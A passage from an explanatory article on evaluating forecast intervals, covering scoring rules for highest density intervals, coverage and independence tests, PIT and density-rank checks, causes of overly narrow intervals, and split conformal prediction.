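- Forecast A spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the first day and 20% evenly between days 2 and 5. Its shortest 80% interval is 0 to 1.
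- Forecast B spreads 80% evenly over the first two days and 20% evenly between days 2 and 5. Its shortest 80% interval is 0 to 2.

Now suppose a forecaster puts 99% weight on A and 1% on B. The interval from 0 to 1 then holds 79.6% of the probability, just short of 80%. The density between days 1 and 2 is very low, so the interval has to extend to 2 to pick up the missing 0.4%. Any positive weight on B, however small, moves the end of the shortest interval from day 1 to day 2.

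Expected scores cannot jump in this way. Suppose that some scoring rule did work. Under A, the interval from 0 to 1 would have to have the lower expected score, say by 3 points. Under B, the interval from 0 to 2 would have to be better, say by 1 point. The expected score under a mixture is the weighted average of the expected scores under A and B, so with a weight w on B, the advantage of the shorter interval is

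3 × (1 − w) − 1 × w = 3 − 4w

At w = 0.75 the two intervals tie. But the interval from 0 to 2 should score strictly better, because it is the only correct report for that mixture. The interval from 0 to 1 holds just 50% of the probability. Margins other than 3 and 1 would move the tie to a different weight but could not remove it, so no scoring rule can work for A, B and all their mixtures.

This argument doesn't apply to the equal-tailed interval, because that interval changes gradually as the weight shifts from A to B. It runs from 0.125 to 3.5 days under A, from 0.167 to 3.5 days with equal weights, and from 0.25 to 3.5 days under B. When the intervals for A and B tie, an interval between them scores better than either, so there is no contradiction.

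Real forecasts seldom have such flat densities, so Brehmer and Gneiting extended the result. For nominal levels above 50%, it holds if forecasters may use some distribution with a limited range, shifted and stretched versions of it, and mixtures of these. For counts, it holds if they may use every distribution with a single peak at some given value of one or more. In *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals* (2019), Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues independently reached a similar result for the class of all distributions with bounded densities. They also adapted one of their arguments to the smallest region of any shape, so the difficulty remains even if the region can have several separate pieces.

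The impossibility arises when a score has to suit forecasts of many different shapes. If every forecast were normal, the shortest interval would be the equal-tailed interval, and Winkler's score would work. If every forecast were exponential, the HDI would always run from zero to the 80% quantile, and a penalty of 5 per day above the upper end would work.

### Related intervals that can be scored

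A modal interval has a fixed length, and the forecaster places it where it holds the most probability. Brehmer and Gneiting proved that modal intervals are elicitable, with essentially one suitable score, which gives a point when the outcome falls inside the interval. If the company asked which window of 16.1 days was most likely to contain the delivery delay, the answer would be 0 to 16.1 days, the same as the 80% HDI. Unlike the HDI, however, a modal interval holds a probability that varies from one forecast to the next, because its length is set in advance. With a mean delay of 20 days, the same window would hold only 55% of the probability.

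Regions with a fixed density cutoff are elicitable too. *Scores for Multivariate Distributions and Level Sets* (2020) derives their scoring functions, known as excess mass scores. The fixed charge of 50 days is one such score, and it leads forecasters to report all delays with a density of at least 1/50, or 0.02 per day. This is the cutoff for the 80% region when the mean delay is 10 days, but the 80% cutoff is 0.01 when the mean is 20 days. The smallest set for a fixed probability cannot be elicited in general, because both its length and its cutoff depend on the forecast.

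### What remains open

Brehmer and Gneiting's proof for continuous outcomes requires a gap of zero probability next to the shortest interval. It therefore does not cover densities that are positive everywhere, including mixtures of normal distributions, which forecasters often use. Fissler and colleagues also left the question open for a class of distributions that largely excludes such gaps, but conjectured that the negative result holds there too.

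The closest later result concerns the mode, the value with the highest density. The shortest interval of a one-peaked density shrinks towards the mode as the nominal level falls towards zero. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, proved that the mode is not elicitable even if every density is smooth and has one peak. Their proof uses densities that are almost flat over a range, with a slight peak that can sit anywhere in that range. Moving the peak can change the mode a lot but hardly changes any expected score.

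The shortest 80% interval of a nearly flat density is similarly unstable, which makes the conjecture plausible but does not prove it for 80% intervals. The case of normal mixtures remains unresolved. For now, an organiser who wants to use HDIs has no established score for them.

### Scoring the whole distribution

The practical solution is to score the predictive distribution and compute the HDI from it afterwards. Forecasters then have no reason to distort the interval, because the organiser's choice of which interval to display does not affect their score.

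The logarithmic score uses only the density at the observed outcome. Written as a penalty, it is −ln f(y). The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole cumulative distribution function F with a step that rises from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

Here 1{x ≥ y} is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. The CRPS has the same units as the outcome and equals the absolute error for a point forecast.

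Under both the CRPS and the logarithmic score, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe. Suppose the delivery forecaster believes the delay follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 days, but reports one with a mean of 7 to make the 80% HDI look sharper (0 to 11.3 days instead of 0 to 16.1). The expected CRPS worsens from 5.0 to 5.3 days, and the expected logarithmic penalty from 3.30 to 3.37.

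The two rules can still rank forecasts differently when the outcome is surprising. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a case count, one with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, the other with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. If 190 cases occur, the first forecast does better on the logarithmic score because its wider spread gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The second does better on a close approximation to the CRPS because its mean was nearer to 190.

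This difference matters for forecasts with separate peaks. In the customs example, the delay is either about 5 or about 25 days, and the forecast all but rules out a delay of 13 days. Yet 13 days gets a CRPS of 4.4, better than the 7.5 for 25 days, because 13 is closer to the middle of the distribution. The logarithmic penalty is 20.5 for 13 days and 2.5 for 25. Bracher and colleagues note that the logarithmic penalty becomes infinite if a forecaster gives the outcome no probability. FluSight capped the penalty at 10, which made the rule improper.

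An organiser who cannot collect whole distributions can ask for many quantiles. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub asked for the median and 11 equal-tailed intervals, with levels from 10% to 98%. Bracher and colleagues explain that the alternative, a common set of bins for case numbers, was impractical when those numbers varied so much between places and over time. They combine the interval scores into a weighted interval score:

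WIS = (½ × |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × Sₖ) / (K + ½)

where m is the median, K the number of intervals and Sₖ the score of the interval with level 1 − αₖ. With many evenly spaced levels, it approximates the CRPS.

A set of quantiles like the Hub's also gives a rough 80% HDI, which is the shortest 80% interval with both ends in the set. For the delivery forecast, this interval would run from the 5% to the 85% quantile. Anyone who knows that delays cannot be negative can instead use the interval from zero to the 80% quantile, which is the exact HDI.

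*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) explains that scores based on a summary of the distribution are typically proper but not strictly proper. Two forecasts with the same 10% and 90% quantiles get the same 80% interval score, even if one has a single peak and the other has two. Their highest density regions may be very different, and a single interval score gives the forecaster no reason to get the shape of the distribution right.

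### Whether to abandon intervals

Askanazi and colleagues saw their negative results as a further reason to replace interval forecasts with density forecasts, which contain more information and have well-understood scores. Diebold (2020), one of Askanazi's co-authors, welcomed Brehmer and Gneiting's answer in a blog post, *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*. He agreed with them that full predictive distributions are the "gold standard" and that intervals are a step towards them.

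Allen and colleagues give the main reason for keeping intervals, which is that people find them easier to understand and communicate than whole distributions. A stock manager who needs a range for next month's demand may have no use for a density curve.

The case against intervals is strongest when a forecaster submits only an interval and nobody has specified which quantiles its endpoints represent. It does not apply to equal-tailed intervals, which have a proper score, or to displaying an interval taken from a distribution that the organiser has scored. An organiser who can collect only one interval per forecast should therefore ask for the equal-tailed one and announce in advance that it will be scored with the interval score.

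## How coverage is checked on new outcomes

An interval can cover past data well but new data poorly. Suppose a company sorts its last ten delivery delays and uses the second-shortest and second-longest as the ends of an 80% interval, so eight of the ten fall within it, counting the two at its ends. If delays are independent and conditions do not change, the next delay is equally likely to take any of 11 places in the order. Only 7 of those places lie between the two ends, so the interval has a 64% chance of containing the next delay. Evaluators therefore measure coverage on outcomes that the forecaster had not seen.

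They rarely want to wait years for enough new outcomes, so they usually replay the past:

1. Choose a forecast date.
2. Fit the model using only the data available on that date.
3. Issue an interval for a later date and record whether it contained the outcome.
4. Move the forecast date forward and repeat until the data run out.

Some evaluators fit the model only once. In *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998) estimated models of daily S&P 500 returns on 4,133 days up to the end of 1978. They then used the models, without refitting them, to forecast each of the 4,298 trading days from 1979 to 1995. Refitting at every step better imitates a forecaster who would have updated the model along the way.

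Leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date gets into the forecast. It can be hard to spot, as when an analyst fills a gap in March's sales with the average of February and April, and then "forecasts" April. Leakage also occurs when an analyst tries ten models on the evaluation period and reports the coverage of the best one, because the choice used the outcomes. Analysts can prevent this by holding back the data from a final period until they have chosen the model.

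Data revisions cause a similar problem. Statistical agencies revise figures for national output long after first publishing them, and health authorities add late reports to earlier weeks' case counts. An analyst who downloads today's version of the data gives the model figures that no forecaster had at the time. The replay should use the version that was available on each forecast date.

The evaluator also has to decide in advance whether to check the intervals against the first published figures or the revised ones. Suppose a forecaster's errors are normal and the 80% intervals are exactly right for the first published figures. If revisions add independent noise with half the standard deviation of those errors, the intervals will contain only 75% of the revised figures.

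### How precisely coverage can be measured

Observed coverage varies by chance, even for a perfect forecaster. If hits are independent and each has probability c, the standard error of the coverage over n intervals is

√(c × (1 − c) / n)

For 100 intervals at 80%, the standard error of the observed coverage is 4 percentage points. Ten years of quarterly forecasts give only 40 intervals, which raises it to 6.3 points. Reducing it to 1 point takes 1,600 intervals.

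Suppose 70 of 100 intervals contain the outcome. The estimated coverage is 70%, with a standard error of 4.6 points if the evaluator calculates it from the estimate itself. A likelihood-ratio test compares how probable this record is at the observed rate and at the nominal level:

LR = 2 × [70 × ln(0.70/0.80) + 30 × ln(0.30/0.20)] = 5.6

If the true coverage is 80%, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. The evaluator would therefore reject the claim of 80% coverage at the 5% level.

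Any number of hits from 72 to 87 would have passed. A forecaster whose true coverage is 75% would fail this test only about one time in five, so passing it is weak evidence of good coverage. Lopez (1999), in *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models*, warned that the available tests of the models US banks use to set capital requirements often classified inaccurate ones as acceptable. These models estimate a loss that the bank should exceed only rarely, so there are few misses to count.

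### Misses that come together

Misses can cluster even when their total number is right. An interval of constant width tends to miss repeatedly in turbulent periods and hardly ever in calm ones. This matters because a company that keeps enough cash to survive one bad week might not survive four in a row.

Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, objected that most evaluations checked only average coverage, even when the size of errors clearly changed over time. He proposed three tests, which Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Madkour (2011), in *Testing interval forecasts*, describe in terms of the sequence of misses:

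- **Average coverage.** The probability of a miss equals the nominal miss rate, for example 20%. The likelihood-ratio test above checks this.
- **Independence.** A miss today does not change the probability of a miss tomorrow.
- **Both together.** The probability of a miss is 20% whatever happened before.

To test independence, the evaluator estimates the probability of a miss separately for days that follow a hit and days that follow a miss. Suppose there are 100 pairs of successive days. In 80 pairs the first day is a hit, and the second is then a miss 10 times (12.5%). In the other 20 pairs the first day is a miss, and the second is a miss 10 times (50%). Overall, 20 of the 100 second days are misses, exactly the nominal rate, so the statistic for average coverage is zero. The independence statistic compares the two separate rates with the single rate of 20%:

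LR = 2 × [(70 ln 0.875 + 10 ln 0.125) + (10 ln 0.5 + 10 ln 0.5) − (80 ln 0.8 + 20 ln 0.2)] = 12.1

This is far above 3.84, so the evaluator would reject independence.

The joint statistic is the sum of the other two, apart from a small adjustment for the first day, and its 5% critical value is 5.99. The joint test can pass a record that fails the test of average coverage. The record of 70 hits in 100 fails the coverage test with a statistic of 5.6, but it passes the joint test if its independence statistic is below about 0.4.

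Christoffersen's independence test compares each day only with the day before, so it can fail to detect other patterns. Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, found it unsuitable for returns on UK share-index futures within the trading day, because the volatility of these returns follows a regular cycle. They used a regression-based test and a modified version of Christoffersen's test instead.

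Dumitrescu and colleagues divide the sequence into blocks and count the misses in each. With 25 intervals per block and a 20% miss rate, the counts should average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. If misses cluster anywhere within the blocks, the counts vary more. The test uses only hits and misses, so it also works for highest density regions with several pieces. In simulations of intervals that should miss 1% of the time, Christoffersen's joint test rejected correct forecasts less often than intended in small samples, while the block test rejected them at close to the stated rate.

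### Forecasts that overlap

With forecasts for more than one step ahead, misses can cluster even if the forecaster does everything right. Suppose a company forecasts its sales three months ahead at the end of every month. An unexpected jump in April that persists can make the January forecast for April, the February forecast for May and the March forecast for June all miss. The forecaster could not have anticipated the jump when making any of the three. More generally, Askanazi and colleagues state that hits from forecasts h steps ahead may be dependent only if they are fewer than h steps apart.

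The wind-speed forecasts by Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery overlap in this way because they are made two hours ahead and there is one for every hour.

Overlap between forecast periods makes the coverage estimate less precise than the usual formula implies. Suppose sales change each month by an independent, normally distributed amount, and the three-month forecasts give the correct probabilities. The correlation between hits is then about 0.30 for neighbouring forecasts and 0.07 for forecasts two months apart. With 100 intervals at 80%, the standard error of the coverage estimate rises from 4.0 to 5.3 percentage points. Coverage of 70% would then be 1.9 standard errors below the nominal 80%, which is no longer quite enough to reject 80% at the 5% significance level.

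An evaluator can include these correlations when calculating the standard error, or split the forecasts into series that don't overlap. Diebold and colleagues suggest splitting them. For 120 monthly forecasts made three months ahead, the evaluator forms three series of 40. One contains the forecasts from January, April, July and October, and the others start in February and March. The evaluator tests each series at 1.7%, a third of the intended 5% significance level, and rejects the forecasts if any series fails. This keeps the overall chance of a false rejection below 5%, but each test uses only 40 outcomes. Diebold and colleagues concede that this is inefficient, though the inefficiency matters little for the very long records common in finance.

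A different kind of dependence arises when a forecaster keeps revising a forecast of one event, such as total rainfall for the year, because all the forecasts share a single outcome. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) proposes drawing a random value from a later forecast and finding the probability an earlier forecast assigned to values below it. If the forecasts are autocalibrated, these probabilities are independent and uniformly distributed, so an evaluator can test the revisions against one another.

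### Average and conditional coverage

Forecast intervals can contain 80% of outcomes on average and still be too narrow at some times and too wide at others. Suppose a hospital forecasts daily admissions with intervals of constant width, which contain 60% of outcomes in winter, when admissions vary a lot, and 100% in summer. If half the days fall in each season, average coverage is 80%, but the hospital is short of beds in winter far more often than it expects and keeps too many free in summer.

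Christoffersen's independence test would probably detect this, because the misses all fall in winter. But if the two kinds of day occur in random order, for example because admissions are harder to predict when a neighbouring hospital is full, each day has a 20% chance of a miss, whatever happened the day before. No test that uses only the sequence of hits and misses can then detect the problem. The evaluator has to separate the two kinds of day and calculate the coverage of each. With 100 days of each kind, the 60% coverage would be five standard errors below the nominal level.

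Conditional coverage, in the broad sense, is coverage within a given kind of situation. Christoffersen's joint test is also called a test of "conditional coverage", but in practice it uses only the previous hits and misses as information about the situation.

Dividing the record into groups makes each coverage estimate less precise. With 100 intervals in ten equal groups, the standard error in each group is 12.6 percentage points. If the evaluator tests each group at the 5% level, there is also a 40% chance that at least one fails even when the forecasts are perfect. It helps to choose a few groups in advance, based on the decisions that depend on them.

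When many variables describe the circumstances of a forecast, an evaluator can use regression instead of separate groups. *Diagnostics for Conditional Density Models and Bayesian Inference Algorithms* (2021) describes a method in which the evaluator records, for many probability levels, whether each outcome fell below the corresponding quantile, then fits a model that predicts this from the circumstances. This gives an estimate of calibration for any set of circumstances, with a band showing how much the estimate would vary by chance. *Towards Instance-Wise Calibration* (2022) extends this approach and uses it to correct the forecasts. The estimate depends on the regression, however, and will be unreliable for circumstances that rarely occur.

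### The probability integral transform

An evaluator who has the whole predictive distribution can check every level at once with the probability integral transform (PIT), the forecast's cumulative probability at the outcome:

u = F(y)

For the delivery forecast, a delay of 6.9 days has a PIT of 0.50 and a delay of 23.0 days has a PIT of 0.90. If a continuous forecast is calibrated, the PIT is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. This is because the PIT is at most 0.9 when the outcome is at or below the 90% quantile, which happens 90% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability.

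The PIT also determines whether an outcome lies in an equal-tailed interval. An outcome is in the 80% interval if its PIT is between 0.1 and 0.9. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) shows that folding the PIT at its midpoint, so that 0.1 and 0.9 become the same value, gives the coverage of equal-tailed intervals at every level. After folding, you can't tell whether a missed outcome was above or below the interval.

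Evaluators usually plot PIT values in a histogram, which should be roughly flat. If the forecasts are too narrow, too many outcomes fall in the tails and the histogram is U-shaped. If the forecasts are too wide, it has a hump in the middle. If they are consistently too low, outcomes fall high in the forecast distributions and the histogram slopes upwards.

A PIT histogram can be flat even when extreme PIT values cluster in time. Diebold and colleagues simulated 8,000 daily returns with alternating calm and turbulent periods. One forecaster estimated the long-run distribution from the first 4,000 days and used it as the forecast for every remaining day. The histogram was almost perfectly flat, but extreme PIT values tended to follow one another. Diebold and colleagues found this by plotting the correlation across days of the PIT values' squared distances from their mean. They recommend such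 plots alongside the histogram, because one-step forecasts that use all past information correctly have PIT values that are independent as well as uniform.

For the S&P 500, forecasts from a fixed normal distribution failed both checks. A model with changing volatility removed the clustering, but slightly too many outcomes still fell in the middle and tails of its forecasts. Allowing for more extreme returns improved the histogram a little. These problems could not have been separated using only the average coverage of one interval.

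*Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) uses several formal tests, which measure different departures from uniformity. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the observed and uniform cumulative distributions, and the Anderson–Darling test gives more weight to the tails. A chi-squared test compares the histogram's bars with their expected heights, and a Ljung–Box test checks for correlation between PIT values up to four steps apart.

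### Bands and bins

The histogram of a calibrated forecast is rarely exactly flat. With 100 outcomes in ten bins, each bar should contain 10 outcomes on average, with a standard error of 3, so the usual 95% band for a single bar runs from about 4 to 16. The chance that at least one of the ten bars falls outside this band is roughly 40%, so a reader who rejects a forecast because of one such bar will often reject a calibrated forecast.

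A simultaneous band is wide enough to contain all the bars at once with 95% probability. The simplest is a Bonferroni band, which gives each of the ten bars a 99.5% band, from about 2 to 18 outcomes. *Simultaneous Inference Bands for Autocorrelations* (2025) develops simultaneous bands for plots of correlation over time, the other half of the check that Diebold and colleagues recommend. It also describes an alternative to the Bonferroni band that can be narrower because it accounts for how the estimates vary together. *Simultaneous inference bands for the PIT histogram*, a discussion paper by Demetrescu, Kießner and Knüppel published by Germany's central bank, addresses the histogram itself.

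The number of bins matters too. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of the field, warns that a few wide bins can hide miscalibration, while many narrow ones can make a calibrated forecast look uneven in a small sample. *On the Calibration of Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2026) examined a method that uses past outcomes to turn single-value predictions into distributions. For global wind-speed forecasts, the histogram looked nearly flat with the usual coarse bins, but finer bins showed PIT values clustered near simple fractions such as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Such clusters may have little effect on an 80% interval, but they show that PIT values can be uneven at finer scales even when the histogram looks flat.

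Evaluators also have to consider whether outcomes share a reference sample. *Why Empirical p-Values Are Not Uniform* (Lis, 2026) examines PIT values calculated by ranking each outcome among a limited number of reference values, a method the European Central Bank recommends for checking banks' risk models. If every outcome uses the same reference sample, the chance errors in that sample affect all the PIT values together. With as many outcomes as reference values, a standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level would then reject about 32% of correct forecasts in large samples. If each outcome has its own independent sample, as with fresh simulations for every forecast, these errors largely average out.

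A rolling reference window, such as the last 252 days, causes a different distortion. The PIT values vary less than independent ones would, because each outcome later becomes a reference value for other outcomes. Lis found that when the number of outcomes was close to the window length, the test result was almost unrelated to the result from exact PIT values.

Standard tests also assume that the evaluator fixes the sample size in advance. Someone who tests a forecast after every new outcome and stops at the first significant result has far more than a 5% chance of rejecting a calibrated forecast. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) avoids this with e-values, which measure evidence against calibration and have an expected value of at most 1 if the forecasts are calibrated. For one-step forecasts, the evaluator can multiply successive e-values, and if the forecasts are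 calibrated, the chance that the running product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) uses e-values to find when inflation forecasts are miscalibrated. To construct the e-values, it estimates the density of the PIT values at each point in time. Plots of these densities show how the forecasts are miscalibrated and how this changes over time, which a single PIT histogram at the end of the sample does not show.

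### A density-rank check for HDIs

Equal-tailed intervals correspond directly to PIT values, but HDIs generally do not. The equivalent check for an HDI uses the probability that the forecast gives to all values at least as dense as the outcome:

H(y) = ∫ f(x) dx, over all x with f(x) ≥ f(y)

*Conditional Density Estimation Tools in Python and R* (2019) calls this the highest probability density value and derives it from Hyndman's highest density regions. A low value means the outcome was among the most likely ones. For the delivery forecast, the density falls steadily as the delay increases from zero, so H equals the PIT, and a delay of 16.1 days has a value of 0.80.

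The outcome lies inside the 80% highest density region exactly when H is at most 0.80. If the forecast is correct, this happens 80% of the time, and the same holds at every other level. H is therefore uniformly distributed, as long as no range of outcomes has equal density. If there are ties, *Coverage and shape of conformal highest-density sets* (2026) shows that breaking them at random restores uniformity.

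*Converting High-Dimensional Regression to High-Dimensional Conditional Density Estimation* (2017) plots the observed coverage of highest density regions against the nominal level, with a 95% confidence interval at each level. If the forecast is calibrated, the points should lie close to the diagonal. The same outcomes determine every point, so the points are not independent evidence.

The density-rank check can reveal surprises that the PIT does not. In the customs example, the delay is either about 5 or about 25 days. A delay of 13 days has an unremarkable PIT of 0.60, but its density-rank value is almost exactly 1 because nearly every other plausible delay has a higher density.

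But a miscalibrated forecast can still pass this check. Suppose the forecast is a standard normal distribution, centred on zero, while the outcomes follow only its positive half. The forecast density at an outcome depends only on the outcome's distance from zero, and that distance has the same distribution whether outcomes follow the full normal or its positive half. H is therefore uniform, and the HDI has perfect coverage at every level, even though no outcome falls below the forecast median. The 80% HDI runs from −1.28 to 1.28, and all the outcomes outside it are above 1.28. Someone who uses the upper end as a safe limit expects outcomes to exceed it 10% of the time, but they do so 20% of the time.

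For a normal forecast, the equal-tailed interval is the same as the highest density interval, so counting its hits would not reveal the problem either. The PIT values do reveal it, because they all lie between 0.5 and 1. Counting misses above and below the interval separately also reveals it. If misses were equally likely on each side, the chance of 20 misses all falling on the same side would be about 1 in 500,000.

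When a forecast is lopsided, the evaluator should expect more of the HDI's misses on one side than the other. The 80% HDI for the delivery delay, for example, should have 20% of outcomes above it and none below. The evaluator therefore needs to know the probability the forecaster gave to each tail, which is another reason to report those probabilities with the interval.

A forecaster who ignores useful information can pass both the PIT and the density-rank check. *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (2023) notes that estimates can have perfect HDI coverage without using the data at all, as the climatological forecaster's intervals do. *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* (2026) shows that, in a model with normal distributions, a forecaster who uses the information wrongly can still pass by widening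 the forecast enough.

In the earlier simulation, μ is everything a forecaster could know about the day's weather. Suppose a forecaster gets the sign of μ wrong and centres the forecast on −μ. The errors then have a variance of 5 instead of 1. If the forecaster states this variance, the intervals have the right coverage at every level and the PIT values are uniform. But the intervals are 2.2 times as wide as the ideal forecaster's, and the average interval score at the 90% level is 9.2, compared with 4.1 for the ideal forecaster and 5.8 for the one who ignores μ. Calculating coverage separately for days with high and low values of μ would also reveal the mistake.

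### Counts

A simple coverage test can reject a perfect forecast of counts. In the machine example, the 80% HDI of 0 to 2 breakdowns a week holds 92% of the probability. If 92 of 100 outcomes fall inside such intervals, the likelihood-ratio statistic against 80% is 11.1, above the rejection threshold of 3.84, even though 92% is the coverage these intervals should have.

The evaluator can avoid this by testing against the probability, p, that each interval actually holds. If p varies from week to week, the expected number of hits is the sum of these probabilities. For independent outcomes, the variance is the sum of p × (1 − p).

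The PIT needs a similar adjustment because a count's cumulative probability rises in jumps. In the machine example, it is 0.37 at zero breakdowns, 0.74 at one and 0.92 at two, so even perfect forecasts give only a few distinct values. A common solution is to draw a random number within the jump at the observed count, so a week without breakdowns gets a value between 0 and 0.37 and a week with one gets a value between 0.37 and 0.74. These randomised values are uniform if the forecast is correct, but the histogram changes slightly each time the evaluator repeats the draw.

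The alternative is to spread each outcome evenly over its jump. In a histogram with ten bins, a week without breakdowns adds 27% of an outcome to each of the first three bars and the remaining 18% to the fourth. The help page *PIT Histograms for Assessing Goodness of Fit of Probability Models* offers both methods and calls this one "expected". The surveillance R package's *Non-Randomized Version of the PIT Histogram (for Count Data)* also implements it. This method gives the same bars every time, but their heights are sums of fractions of outcomes, so the bands for ordinary histograms do not apply exactly.

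The density-rank check needs random draws too. In this example, zero breakdowns and one breakdown are equally likely, and their combined probability is 74%. Without randomisation, both would get a value of 0.74, and no outcome could get a lower value. The evaluator should give each week with zero or one breakdown a random value between 0 and 0.74.

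## Why intervals are often too narrow and how they are recalibrated

In a long-running Duke University survey, financial executives forecast the return on the S&P 500 share index over the next year. They name one return that they think the market has a 1-in-10 chance of falling below and another that they think it has a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding, which together form an 80% equal-tailed interval. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) found that only 31.5% of the intervals from quarterly surveys between 2001 and 2017 contained the actual return.

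The executives' forecasts were unbiased on average, since their mean of 5.0% equalled the mean return. But their intervals averaged 14.3 percentage points in width, while the middle 80% of twelve-month returns from 1950 to 2018 spanned 40.6 points. If returns are normally distributed with their observed standard deviation of 17.1 points, an interval 14.3 points wide and centred on the mean contains only 32% of them, so the narrow width is enough to explain the low coverage.

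All the executives in each survey try to predict the same return, so their intervals tend to miss together. In the survey for the first quarter of 2008, none of the 280 intervals contained the following year's return of −47.2%. The surveys include thousands of forecasts but cover only about 16 separate years. Even with only 16 independent outcomes, coverage of 31.5% is nearly five standard errors below 80%. The evidence that executives got worse is weaker, because the drop in coverage from 36.8% to 24.0% after mid-2011 depends on only about six years of returns.

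### The record of statistical and machine-learning methods

Statistical methods usually come closer to their nominal level. The organisers of the M4 competition asked for 95% intervals for 100,000 time series. They reported that the two most accurate entries came close to 95% coverage, while most methods' intervals were too narrow.

Time-series foundation models are a newer approach. They are trained on large collections of series and can then forecast a new series without further training. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them on six datasets, including 70 series of daily sales from the M5 competition. For each quantile from 10% to 90%, it compared the stated level with the share of outcomes below that quantile. The average gap was generally around 5 percentage points or less, except on a difficult dataset of patent counts. The M5 result is less convincing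 for two of the models because their training data included M5.

A gap of 5 percentage points can still matter, because an 80% interval whose ends are both 5 points too close to the middle has only 70% coverage. But the errors Adler and colleagues found did not consistently make short-range intervals too narrow. Their two comparison methods, the standard statistical model ARIMA and the neural network N-BEATS, tended to give intervals that were too wide.

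A larger test, *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), covered 14 models on 55 dataset configurations and found big differences between them. The average gap ranged from 4.8 points for Moirai-Large to 14.7 for Sundial, whose 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes. On Seattle traffic data, Chronos-2's 90% intervals contained 77% of outcomes. TiRex's average gap was 5.0 points, close to the 4.8 points that *From Tables to Time* (2025) measured on 81 tasks.

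Adler and colleagues contrast time-series models with language models, which earlier studies found overconfident when answering questions. They suggest that the difference comes from training, because time-series models are trained to minimise a penalty that is lowest when their predicted quantiles are correct. But the language-model studies measured confidence in answers, so they do not show how often a language model's forecast intervals would contain the outcome.

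### Causes of narrow intervals

Forecasters often treat estimated parameters as exact, which makes their intervals too narrow. Suppose a company estimates the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution from ten past values and uses them to calculate an 80% interval. On average, the interval will contain only 75% of new values, because it ignores the errors in both estimates. With 40 past values, coverage rises to 79%.

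**Choice of model.** Choosing the model with the smallest past errors makes forecast intervals too narrow. Suppose ten models are equally good, and the company estimates the spread of each one's errors from 20 past forecasts. If these errors are normal and independent between models, the smallest of the ten estimates will typically be about 24% too low. An 80% interval based on that estimate will contain about 67% of outcomes. Competing models usually make similar errors, which reduces this effect.

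Bayesian forecasts can allow for uncertainty about parameters by averaging over their plausible values. But Deliu and Liseo (2025) warn in *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* that the resulting highest density intervals can have the wrong coverage if the model itself is wrong. The stated probability is calculated from the model and prior assumptions, so it may not match how often actual outcomes fall inside the intervals.

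**Thin tails.** A normal distribution gives very little probability to extreme outcomes. Suppose a forecaster uses a normal distribution with the correct mean and variance, but outcomes follow Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. The 80% intervals will contain 89% of outcomes, which is too many, but the 99% intervals will contain only 97.9%, so outcomes will fall outside them about twice as often as they should. Adler and colleagues measured interval coverage only at levels from 20% to 80%, which may help explain why they found that versions of the foundation models with normal forecasts gave intervals that were too wide.

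**Structural change.** An interval based on past errors assumes that future errors will be similar. If the standard deviation of normal errors doubles, the coverage of an 80% interval falls to 48%. If the spread stays the same but the outcomes shift by one standard deviation, coverage falls to 60%.

People are often overconfident and give intervals that are too narrow, even when historical data are easy to find. Boutros and colleagues list possible explanations, such as adjusting too little from an initial guess and looking for confirming evidence, but they cannot tell from their data which one applies to the executives they studied. *Managerial Miscalibration*, by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, reports that executives who were miscalibrated about the stock market were similarly miscalibrated about their own firms. Their coverage was worst when uncertainty was high.

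Feedback helped only a little. After a miss, the executives widened their next interval from 12.3 points by an average of 2 points. At that rate, it would take more than 14 misses to reach the historical width of 40.6 points. The adjustment also shrank with experience, from 3.0 points after the first miss to zero by the ninth. Boutros and colleagues explain this with a model of Bayesian learning, in which someone already confident that the market varies little changes that belief only slightly after a surprising return.

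### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction corrects the width without identifying which of these causes is responsible. The most practical version, split conformal prediction, sets aside some past cases and uses the forecast errors on them to determine the width. Suppose the company wants 80% intervals for delivery delays:

1. It fits a forecasting model to some of its past deliveries and keeps nine others for calibration.
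2. It forecasts the nine delays and calculates the absolute errors. In order, they are 0.4, 0.9, 1.3, 2.0, 2.6, 3.5, 4.1, 5.8 and 9.2 days.
3. It multiplies the nominal level by one more than the number of errors and rounds up if necessary. Here, 0.8 × 10 = 8, so it takes the eighth-smallest error, 5.8 days.
4. It adds and subtracts this error from each new forecast. For a forecast of 12 days, the interval is 6.2 to 17.8 days.

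The extra one in step 3 accounts for the new delivery. If the old and new errors are ranked together from smallest to largest, the new error is equally likely to take any of the ten places, so the chance that it is no larger than the eighth-smallest old error is 80%. If the company used the seventh-smallest old error instead, the chance would be only 70%.

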